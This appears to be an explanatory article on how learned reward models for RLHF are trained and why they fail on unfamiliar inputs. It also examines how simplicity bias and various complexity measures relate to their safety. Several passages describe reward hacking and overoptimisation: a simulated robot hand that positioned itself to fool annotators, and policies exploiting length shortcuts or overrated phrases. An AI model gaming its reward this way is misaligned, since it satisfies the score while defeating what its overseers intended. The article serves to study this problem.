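# Simplicity bias and out-of-distribution generalisation of learned reward models

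## How reward models are trained and why they meet unfamiliar inputs

A reward model is a learned function that takes an output of another system, such as a chatbot's reply to a question, and returns a single number estimating how good people would judge that output to be. Developers use reward models when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. For example, most readers can tell whether a reply is tactful or a summary is fair, but writing a program that can do so is much harder. People also cannot read everything a large language model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of judgements, fit a function to them, and use it to score the rest.

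Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became famous with ChatGPT. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. First, people compare outputs from an existing model. Developers then fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model, usually called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. The intended reward, which is the scoring function the designers want, enters this procedure only through people's judgements, which reflect it imperfectly.

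### Fitting a score to comparisons

A training example consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the better one. Comparisons are popular because people find them easier than numerical ratings, which also vary more between annotators, as Casper and colleagues note. The six public datasets used in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) each hold between roughly 8,000 and 115,000 training comparisons. Some of the labels come from people and others from an AI system.

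A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition. In the default design, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the language model reads the prompt and the response, and a single linear layer converts the model's internal representation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number, the score. We write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x.

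To connect scores with comparisons, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a strength, exp(r), and sets the chance that a response wins equal to its share of the combined strength. For responses a and b this comes to

P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

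loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted chance that the preferred response wins is about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the predicted chance would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. The correction to the score difference equals one minus the predicted chance, so it is more than four times as large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

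*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the loss unchanged. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the comparisons do not determine how a reply to one prompt should score against a reply to another. The loss also contains no term for responses that nobody compared, so the scores the reward model gives them are a by-product of fitting other cases.

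The labels are also noisy. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers in earlier RLHF projects. The Bradley–Terry model treats this disagreement as random, but comparisons don't record how much better one response is than the other. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values type A outputs at 1, and values type B outputs at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. Type A wins most comparisons, although type B has a higher average value of 4.

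### How using the score changes the outputs

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Most pipelines add a penalty for straying. The objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write it, is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

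The reference is typically the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The system generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In tests with n = 4, Le and colleagues found that reward models that ranked pairs more accurately also picked better responses.

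Reward models are used for a different task from the one they are trained on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers fit the reward function to compare outputs but then use it to train an agent, and a function that compares outputs well may still produce a poor policy. Annotators compared whatever outputs the earlier model produced. Selection and reinforcement learning instead favour outputs that score highly, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

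Suppose one response in 200 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates so badly that any response with the phrase beats any response without it. The phrase appears in about 1% of the labelled pairs, so it does little damage to measured accuracy. Under best-of-100 selection, at least one candidate contains the phrase about 39% of the time, and a response with the phrase is then selected. Selection therefore raises the share of responses with the phrase from 0.5% to about 39%. Reinforcement learning can raise it further, because it can make each response more likely to contain the phrase.

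Casper and colleagues write that the reward model tends to be inaccurate outside its training distribution, and that the policy learns to produce outputs there. Developers usually respond by periodically collecting fresh labels on the policy's new outputs. Doing this often wastes labels, but if they wait too long, the policy can move into regions where the scores mean little.

### Three kinds of shift

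An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. For reward models, it helps to distinguish between new wording, new subject matter, and the shift that optimisation causes.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, measured how new wording and new subject matter affect reward models' accuracy. They trained reward models of the standard design on top of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, once on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and once on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. For the chat models, the new wording came from GPT-4.1, which paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For the mathematics models, the new wording came from problems in a different mathematics benchmark, and the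 new subjects were chat and code. The figures are the average share of pairs the models put in the right order, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training data | Held-out pairs | New wording | New subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | 97.1% | 98.8% | 50.5% |

The mathematics models coped with new wording but did no better than chance on new subjects. The chat models became less accurate on both. The difficulty of judging mathematics and code cannot fully explain the chat models' loss of accuracy on those subjects. Razin and colleagues also trained implicit reward models on the same chat data. These models take the score from the probability that a language model gives to the response. They were 72.0% accurate on the same mathematics and code tests, against 64.6% on held-out chat.

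Outside controlled experiments, these shifts occur together. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, and it ordered 79.3% of held-out pairs correctly. On Anthropic Helpful, another dataset about helpfulness, it ordered 61.0% correctly. The same Llama model trained directly on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there, so nearly 7 of the 18 lost points reflect lower accuracy on that dataset even with direct training, and nearly 12 reflect the move between datasets. The cause of that 12-point drop is hard to isolate because the datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long, and the annotators followed different protocols. Some of the apparent errors may reflect differences in what the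 two groups of annotators preferred.

Optimisation causes a different kind of shift from a translated reply or a coding question, which arrives for reasons unrelated to the reward model's mistakes. An optimised policy changes its outputs in whatever direction raises the score, even when the rise comes from one of those mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as pushing outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score. This shift is easy to miss because it is gradual, and the errors can grow as it continues.

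### Underspecification, shortcuts and two ways to go wrong

If every preferred reply in a dataset is both more accurate and longer than its rival, a function that scores accuracy and a function that counts words will rank every pair the same way. This is an example of underspecification, in which several functions fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs, such as a short correct answer paired with a long wrong one. More data of the same kind would not help, and Casper and colleagues stress that many functions can fit equally well even with infinite training data.

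Word count in this example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the judgements in the training data but is not what makes an output good. Real shortcuts are usually less reliable. In the data that Le and colleagues used, the longer response is preferred in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, so a model that always chose the longer response would beat chance. On RAIL, a dataset about harmlessness, the figure is 34%, so the same model would do much worse than chance.

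Reward hacking happens when a policy gets high reward-model scores in ways that do not serve the intended reward. For example, a policy trained against the word-counter could score highly by repeating itself. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Annotators saw only flat images, and the hand learned to position itself between the object and the viewer, which looked to them like reaching it.

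Overoptimisation means optimising a reward model past the point where the intended reward starts to fall. With the word-counter, the first extra sentences might add useful explanation, so score and usefulness rise together. Later sentences are filler, which raises the score but makes the response less useful. In early RLHF work on language models, training without a KL penalty often led models to produce nonsensical text.

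### What held-out accuracy can and cannot show

The standard way to check a reward model is to measure its accuracy on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher, with half credit for ties.

If two reward functions order every pair from this source identically and differ only on other inputs, their held-out accuracy is equal, however large the test set. If they order a few pairs from the source differently, their expected accuracies can differ by at most the probability of drawing such a pair. If that probability is one in 10,000, a random test set of 1,728 pairs, the size of the UltraFeedback test set in the experiments of Le and colleagues, would contain no such pair about 84% of the time. But an optimised policy might constantly produce the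 kind of response that is rare in the source.

Razin and colleagues showed this in a small experiment. Each prompt asked whether a language model agreed with some statement. The researchers wrote four preferred responses expressing agreement and four dispreferred ones expressing disagreement. They trained standard and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss. Both types were perfectly accurate on the original responses, even with new prompts, so further tests using those eight responses could not have distinguished them. When the researchers reworded the responses, the standard reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, ranking nearly every pair in the wrong order.

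Testing a reward model on other datasets helps, but only for the inputs those datasets include. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends evaluating policies during training with tests that are independent of the reward model used to train them, and watching for outputs that have unusually high reward but weak independent support.

### Is the simpler reward the safer one?

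If many reward functions fit the judgements, the one a developer ends up with depends largely on the training procedure, which tends to produce functions of low complexity. This tendency is called simplicity bias. Complexity here means, roughly, the length of the description a function needs, though researchers measure it in several ways. Simplicity bias raises the question of whether the simpler rewards that fit the data are also safer.

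There is a decent case for preferring the simpler function. A more complicated function that fits the data equally well contains details the data did not require, and each of these can make the score wrong on a new input and might let a policy earn reward it doesn't deserve. Complicated functions can also fit annotators' mistakes, which are common at agreement rates like those above.

The argument against simplicity bias is that it can lead a reward model to learn a crude cue, such as word count, instead of what people want from a reply, which is probably more complex. If both functions fit the human comparisons used for training, a bias towards simplicity selects the word count, and a policy can then raise its reward by writing much longer replies. Much therefore depends on whether the comparisons rule out such cues.

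## How the simplicity of a reward model is measured

Measures of a function's simplicity may count the bits needed to describe it, examine the weights of the network that computes it, or examine how its output depends on its input. Most come from general work on learning and compression. Applying them to reward models takes some care, because two reward functions can agree on every comparison even though one is far more complicated.

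### Parameter count

The crudest measure is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. It is easy to compute, and classical statistics gives a reason to use it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that if every parameter setting produces a different function, the complexity penalty for a model with d parameters and n training examples is (d/2) log n.

Neural networks break this condition because many settings of the weights compute the same function. They also tend to have far more parameters than a task requires. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that adjusting just 200 parameters was enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to reach 90% of full performance on a fine-tuning task.

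A more basic problem for reward models is that parameter count can't distinguish between the things a model might have learned, although it does limit what the model could learn. For example, two 8-billion-parameter models are equally simple by this measure even if one has learned to count words and the other has learned the intended reward.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A word counter has low complexity because it needs only a line of code, while a table of a million arbitrary scores has high complexity because no program that reproduces it can be much shorter than the table. K depends only on the function, not on the network that computes it.

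No algorithm can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would mean checking every shorter one, and no procedure can always determine whether a program will finish. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan et al., 2025) describes an approximation that considers only programs within fixed limits on time and memory, and that falls towards K as the limits grow. In practice researchers only have upper bounds on K, so they can show that a function is simple by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one is little evidence that the function is complex.

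K also depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, switching languages changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every function, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This constant is negligible for sufficiently complex functions but can matter a great deal for rewards. Suppose a language has a pretrained language model as a built-in command. A program could then use a few hundred bits to prompt the model to judge whether a reply is helpful. In an ordinary language, the program would have to include the model itself, which takes 128 billion bits if it has 8 billion weights at 16 bits each. A program that rewards replies by counting words is short in both languages. The difference in K between this shortcut and something close to the intended reward is therefore modest in the first language and enormous in the second.

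Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes the general form of this objection, that someone could choose a language to suit any notion of simplicity on finite data. Musat also mentions a possible solution from Ebtekar and colleagues, who favour programs that are short given the information already available. This approach seems closer to what matters for a reward model that starts out as a language model.

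### Minimum description length

Minimum description length charges for mistakes as well as for complexity. Imagine a sender who wants to transmit the labels in a preference dataset to a receiver who already has the prompts and responses. The sender first transmits a reward function h, and then the extra bits the receiver needs to recover the labels from h's predictions. The total is

L(h) = −log₂ α(h) + Σ −log₂ P(preferred response beats rejected response, according to h)

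Here α(h) is the probability of h under an agreed prior. The sum is the Bradley–Terry loss over all comparisons in the dataset, converted to bits. The method selects the reward function with the smallest total.

For example, if the receiver has no useful reward function, sending the labels for 10,000 comparisons takes one bit each, or 10,000 bits. A length rule that is right 59% of the time, as in the Anthropic Helpful data, reduces this to about 9,765 bits. A reward function that is right 75% of the time reduces it to about 8,113, assuming that each function is equally confident about every pair. The more accurate function has the smaller total, counting both its description and the labels, if its description is at most about 1,650 bits longer than the length rule's. With 100,000 comparisons, its description can be about 16,500 bits longer. More data can therefore justify a more complex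 reward function, but only if the extra complexity improves the predictions. If a shortcut and the intended reward fit the labels equally well, the one with the shorter description has the smaller total however large the dataset is.

The prior α raises the same problem as the programming language did for K, since a different prior makes different functions count as simple. Shaw and colleagues prove that some priors are as good as any other, up to an additive constant, and that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can approach this guarantee as their size grows. Finding the minimum is harder. Their objective favoured a low-complexity solution to an algorithmic task that the researchers had built by hand, but standard training methods failed to find such solutions from random starting weights.

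### Compressing the outputs

An approach that needs less computation is to compress a list of the function's outputs, without considering the program. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* for small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so they wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, one output for each input in a fixed order. They then computed the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when the string has many repeated pieces and is based on the same idea as common file compressors.

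Lempel–Ziv complexity can be computed from outputs alone, so it works on any network. But it misses patterns that don't appear as repetition. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, yet a Lempel–Ziv compressor would treat them much like random bits. The order of the inputs also matters, since shuffling them can hide the pattern in a simple function. Listing every input is impossible for a chat reward model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens. A researcher would have to choose a sample of responses and an order for them, and either choice could change the result.

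### Weight norm

The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. Researchers choose a power p and add up |w|^p over all the weights w, so p = 2 gives the sum of squares. Weight decay, a standard part of training, pushes this quantity down. Computing it takes one pass over the weights.

Musat proved a surprisingly tight connection between weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ. Among all the networks that compute a given function, take the one with the smallest norm. Then, as K grows,

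(smallest norm)^p / δ^p ~ K / log₂ K

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. For a function with K = 1,000,000 bits, log₂ K is about 19.9, so the right-hand side is about 50,000.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Each non-zero weight has size at least δ and so adds at least 1 to the scaled norm, which means a network with a scaled norm of N has at most N non-zero weights. Recording the position of each one takes about log₂ N bits, so a program of roughly N log₂ N bits can describe the network. In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a weight matrix and adds a small circuit to read it. The logarithm appears because most of the information is in the positions of the weights. In the example, each of the 50,000 weights carries about 20 bits.

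The theorem has serious limits for reward models. It applies to looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly with a growing memory, whereas the default reward model passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. It is also asymptotic. In Musat's construction, the matrix that stores a million-bit program would have about 375,000 non-zero entries, so 50,000 is only a rough guide even at that size. Finally, the theorem is about the smallest norm of any network that computes the function. A small measured norm shows that the function is simple, but training may end with a norm much larger than the minimum, so a simple function may also have a large measured norm.

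Musat also derives a generalisation bound from the norm. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, the error rate is at most roughly N log₂ N divided by the number of training examples. With N = 50,000, this bound falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only with more than about 780,000 examples. The largest of the six preference datasets mentioned earlier has about 115,000 comparisons. The bound also applies only to new examples from the training distribution, so it does not limit the error rate under the distribution shifts that matter most here.

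Doubling the weights of a reward model's final linear layer doubles every score and increases the weight norm, but the model still ranks every pair the same way. This further complicates using the norm to measure simplicity.

### Stability under noise in the weights

A network that stores its solution in a few precise weights should break when those weights change. If many nearby settings work equally well, the weights need less precision, so the solution takes fewer bits to specify. *The Local Learning Coefficient (2023)* quantifies this idea as a number, λ, using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

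λ is defined using the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds that of the trained network by at most ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ. Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with two-parameter models. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ = 1. If one parameter has no effect on the loss, λ = 1/2, and a more degenerate shape gives λ = 1/4. Specifying a setting to within a loss tolerance of ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so for ε = 1/256 the three models need 8, 4 and 2 bits, even though they have the same number of parameters. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which recovers the classical penalty for parameter count.

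For a large network, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Urdshals and colleagues compared such estimates with a more practical test on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more allowed values, and the relationship was close to linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). The fits left out some training checkpoints, and the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings.

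λ measures how weight changes affect the loss on the data, so it doesn't capture changes that leave this loss the same but alter the scores of responses that nobody compared. A reward model could therefore have a low λ even if its scores on unusual responses depend heavily on small details of its weights.

### How the score uses the input

Sensitivity is how much the score changes when the input changes slightly. For a yes-or-no function of several bits, it is the number of single-bit changes that flip the output, averaged over inputs. For a reward model, one can replace, add or delete a word and compare the change in score with the usual spread of scores. Trying 20 substitutes for each word of a 300-word reply takes 6,000 evaluations. Low sensitivity is not always desirable, because one wrong digit can ruin a mathematical answer and the intended reward should change when that happens. Sensitivity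 also doesn't track description length. For example, a rule that rewards replies with an even number of words is very short, but adding any word changes the score.

Another measure is how many bits of information the model keeps about its input. If a network converts every reply into one of eight equally common internal states and uses only that state to compute the score, it keeps 3 bits. Real networks have thousands of continuous internal values, so the quantity is hard to estimate, and researchers often have to add noise to make it meaningful. Some developers limit this information during training, a method known as an information bottleneck. The measure doesn't reflect how hard the information is to compute. The even-number rule and a judgement about whether a proof is valid each keep one bit, although the judgement is much harder to compute.

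The easiest measures to understand are the number of features a reward uses and the depth of a decision tree that reproduces it. Depth is the largest number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach a score. Both measures depend on which features and questions are available. If "is this reply honest?" counts as one question, honesty is a very simple reward. Neural reward models aren't decision trees, so researchers have to fit a simpler model to their scores and measure that instead. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) points out that the fitted model will usually not be equivalent to the original. It could therefore miss the rare errors that a policy would exploit.

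### An example where the measures disagree

As an example, three reward functions score replies of 1 to 1,024 tokens, with every length equally common. The first scores each reply as its length in tokens. The second depends on whether the prompt asks for a brief answer, as half the prompts do. If it does, replies under 50 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, and for all other prompts these scores are reversed. The third is a lookup table that gives a score of 1 to each of 5,000 preferred replies from the training data and 0 to everything else.

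To compare description lengths, suppose the length rule takes 20 characters of code and the conditional rule takes 100, at 8 bits per character. The lookup table stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each reply. To compare tree depths, suppose each node can test whether the prompt asks for brevity, or whether the reply's length or fingerprint exceeds some threshold. The last column shows how much information the score carries about a new prompt and reply.

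| Reward function | Description length | Tree depth | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer is better | about 160 bits | 10 | 10 bits |
| Conditional rule | about 800 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| Lookup table | about 320,000 bits | 14 | 0 bits |

Each measure makes a different function the simplest. The shortcut has the shortest description. The lookup table's score carries the least information, but only because the table gives every new reply the same score, so it can't rank them. On its training data, where half the replies are on its list, the table's score carries 1 bit. Researchers look for this kind of rote learning more directly with counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a given example. The conditional rule is probably closest to what people want, and it has the shallowest tree, but only because "does the prompt ask for a brief answer?" counts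 as a single question.

A claim that training favours simple rewards, or that simple rewards are safer, therefore means little until someone specifies the measure.

### Equivalent rewards

Reward functions have another problem that ordinary classifiers do not. Adding a prompt-only term c(x) to a reward model r(x, y) leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, because comparisons depend only on score differences. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF (2025)* shows that the factor exp(c(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator.

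Adding a function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward r(x, y) does not change the optimal policy. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each reply y a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every reply to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. *Direct Preference Optimization (2023)* therefore treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

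But c(x) can be arbitrarily complicated. If it assigns a random 16-bit number to each of 50,000 prompts, it adds about 800,000 bits to the description of the reward without changing any preferences.

A similar problem arises when an agent receives rewards over many steps. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Potential shaping picks any function Φ of the state and replaces the reward with

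R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent moves from A to B to a goal, gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and has γ = 0.9. Its discounted total is 0.9. If the potential Φ is 5 at A, −3 at B and 0 at the goal, shaping changes the two rewards from 0 and 1 to −7.7 and 4, and the total becomes −7.7 + 0.9 × 4 = −4.1. The total has fallen by 5, the potential of the starting state. Every other route from A to the goal also loses 5, so the best route stays the same even though the individual rewards look very different.

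Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term can change the optimal policy in some environment. The prompt-only term is closely related to potential shaping, because shaping changes the total reward by −Φ(prompt) if a language model earns reward token by token without discounting and the potential Φ of a finished reply is zero.

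Complexity should therefore apply to a whole class of equivalent rewards. For any measure C, the natural definition is

C(class of r) = the smallest C(r′) among all r′ equivalent to r

Measuring a reward's simplicity also requires deciding which rewards count as equivalent. Doubling a reward preserves the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β, and it also changes the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Other transformations preserve the optimal policy only in particular environments. For example, if an action leads to one of several states at random, moving reward between those states while keeping the average fixed preserves the optimal policy only as long as the probabilities stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterises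 the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies. A larger class of equivalent rewards often contains a simpler member, but it can also group together rewards that lead to different behaviour in a new environment, so a smaller class is safer for out-of-distribution questions.

### Comparing rewards with EPIC

Once equivalence is settled, researchers can ask how far apart two rewards are. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance for this purpose. It first converts each reward to a standard form that is the same however the reward was shaped:

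C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the average is over random states S and S′ and a random action A. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms on a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, and the maximum is 1.

EPIC doesn't measure simplicity, and its standard form is not necessarily the simplest member of the class. Standardising a chat reward can also make it more complex. Subtracting the average score of several replies to each prompt would remove any term c(x) that depends only on the prompt, but it would turn "longer is better" into "longer than a typical reply to this prompt is better", which takes more bits to describe.

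EPIC can show whether an apparently complicated reward is equivalent to a simple one. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. A reward learned from preference comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.069 from the true reward. A policy trained on the learned reward scored −5.57, compared with −5.19 for a policy trained on the true reward.

The researchers also designed a reward, called Mirage, to make the method fail. It matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. On transitions from random exploration, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, yet a policy trained on it scored −30.4. When the sample also included an expert's routes, which often got past the wall, the distance rose to 0.397. Mirage adds only one location and one number to the true reward, so a small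 difference in description length can lead to a much worse policy.

Later work identified two weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions (2022)* notes that EPIC's standard form uses the reward model's scores for transitions outside its training distribution, where they are inaccurate. *STARC (2023)* proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

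### Simplifying a learned reward

Researchers have tested several of these measures only on networks other than reward models. The Lempel–Ziv results come from small Boolean classifiers, the estimates of λ from Pythia, and the description-length experiment from transformers on an algorithmic task. Musat's result is a theorem without experiments. Jenner and Gleave did work with learned rewards, but for small control tasks and with synthetic preferences.

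One method searches a class of equivalent rewards for the simplest one. It represents the potential Φ as a table or a neural network and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise a loss. One loss is the average size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The other is the average change between consecutive rewards, which favours smooth ones. The method only needs to evaluate the original reward, so it works however that reward was learned. Gradient descent may miss the minimum, so the result is an upper bound on the complexity of the simplest reward in the class.

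The method worked well on rewards that Jenner and Gleave had complicated on purpose. In a 10 × 10 grid, the true reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They shaped this reward with either the distance to the goal or random numbers, and the method recovered something close to the original.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. In the grid, rewards learned from preference comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, and rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Part of the reason may be that these reward models were tables with a separate number for each transition, so nothing favoured a general rule. Jenner and Gleave used small neural networks for mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The simplified rewards for this task were much cleaner than the originals, especially when the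 synthetic preferences rewarded partial progress, but some noise remained.

The noise in the learned rewards probably reflects real errors rather than potential shaping. When Jenner and Gleave shaped the true mountain car reward themselves, the method recovered simple, noise-free versions of it, but it did not remove the noise from the learned rewards. Although potential shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, it can make a reward easier or harder to optimise, so a policy trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

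## Why training favours simple reward functions

Researchers have traced simplicity bias to two sources. Most settings of a neural network's weights compute simple functions, so a search through the weights is likely to find a simple function. Gradient descent, the standard training method, also fits simple patterns before complicated ones. Most of the evidence comes from small classifiers, but much of the theory applies to reward models too, because the Bradley–Terry loss trains them to classify which of two responses is better.

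### Random weights already favour simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) picked a network's weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function the untrained network computed each time. They used the kind of seven-input yes-or-no network described earlier, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions of its inputs. Some functions came up many times. If all the functions were equally likely, the researchers would almost certainly never have drawn the same one twice. The curve they fitted to the frequencies implies that the most common function appears about once in every 89 draws.

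The frequent functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Frequency also tracked other measures, including sensitivity and the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, so the result doesn't depend on one definition of simplicity. The researchers expected this pattern from a general bound on input-output maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability of drawing function f, K(f) is an approximation to its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f). The bound shows that any strong bias must be towards simplicity, but it does not prove that a network is biased, so the experiment was needed.

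An informal explanation is that a function which ignores most of its inputs leaves many weights free to take almost any value, so a large share of weight settings compute it. A function with an arbitrary answer for every input constrains far more of the weights.

### What happens when the bias is weaker

Any one complex function is improbable, but there are many more complex functions than simple ones. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1 the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With α = 0.8, adding 100 bits of complexity multiplies the combined probability by 2²⁰, or about a million, so a random draw will almost always be complex.

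In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of their 2023 preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the bias to see how it affects generalisation. They used ten-layer networks with the same seven inputs and the tanh activation function (the nonlinear step inside each artificial neuron), in which the bias weakens as the initial weights become more spread out. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, every level of complexity was about equally likely. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they were more likely.

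The researchers trained networks with a stronger and a weaker simplicity bias on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training set perfectly, and picking one of these at random does no better than chance on the test. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

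The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. If reward models behave the same way, they will tend to learn something simpler than what the annotators intended, even when they fit every comparison.

It may seem odd that random weights say anything about trained networks. Mingard and colleagues connect the two with Bayes' rule. They treat P(f) as a prior and discard every function that makes a mistake on the training data. Averaged over training sets of m examples, the probability of ending up with f is then roughly proportional to

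P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m

where ε(f) is the share of all inputs that f gets wrong. A simplified version of this formula, which groups functions by complexity, closely matched what the trained networks learned.

To apply the formula to rewards, suppose a shortcut is 20 bits simpler than the intended reward and P(f) halves with each bit. The shortcut starts out about a million times as likely as the intended reward. If it ranks 1% of comparisons wrongly, about 1,380 comparisons cancel that advantage. If it ranks every comparison in the training distribution correctly, the advantage never shrinks, as with minimum description length. The calculation assumes perfectly reliable labels, which preference data lack.

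Larger networks followed the same pattern on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the MNIST experiments, corrupting 25% or 50% of the labels made the target more complex and reduced the advantage of the strongly biased networks. This is relevant to preference data, where annotators disagree at similar rates.

Researchers disagree about how much gradient descent adds to this bias. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the functions that networks learn under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, with those that random sampling would produce. The functions' probabilities under the two methods were similar enough for the paper to conclude that SGD is not the primary source of the bias. Training details still matter somewhat. The 2023 preprint by Mingard and colleagues cites work in which smaller batches improved generalisation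 by up to 5%.

All these networks started from random weights, but a reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias at initialisation.

### Gradient descent fits simple patterns first

Even if SGD has little effect on which solution training reaches, it affects the order in which a network learns. Kalimeris and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared a network during training with shallower networks on an image classification task. Early on, a shallow network could account for nearly everything the deeper network had learned about the labels. Later the deeper network outperformed the shallow one but retained what both had learned, even once it began to overfit.

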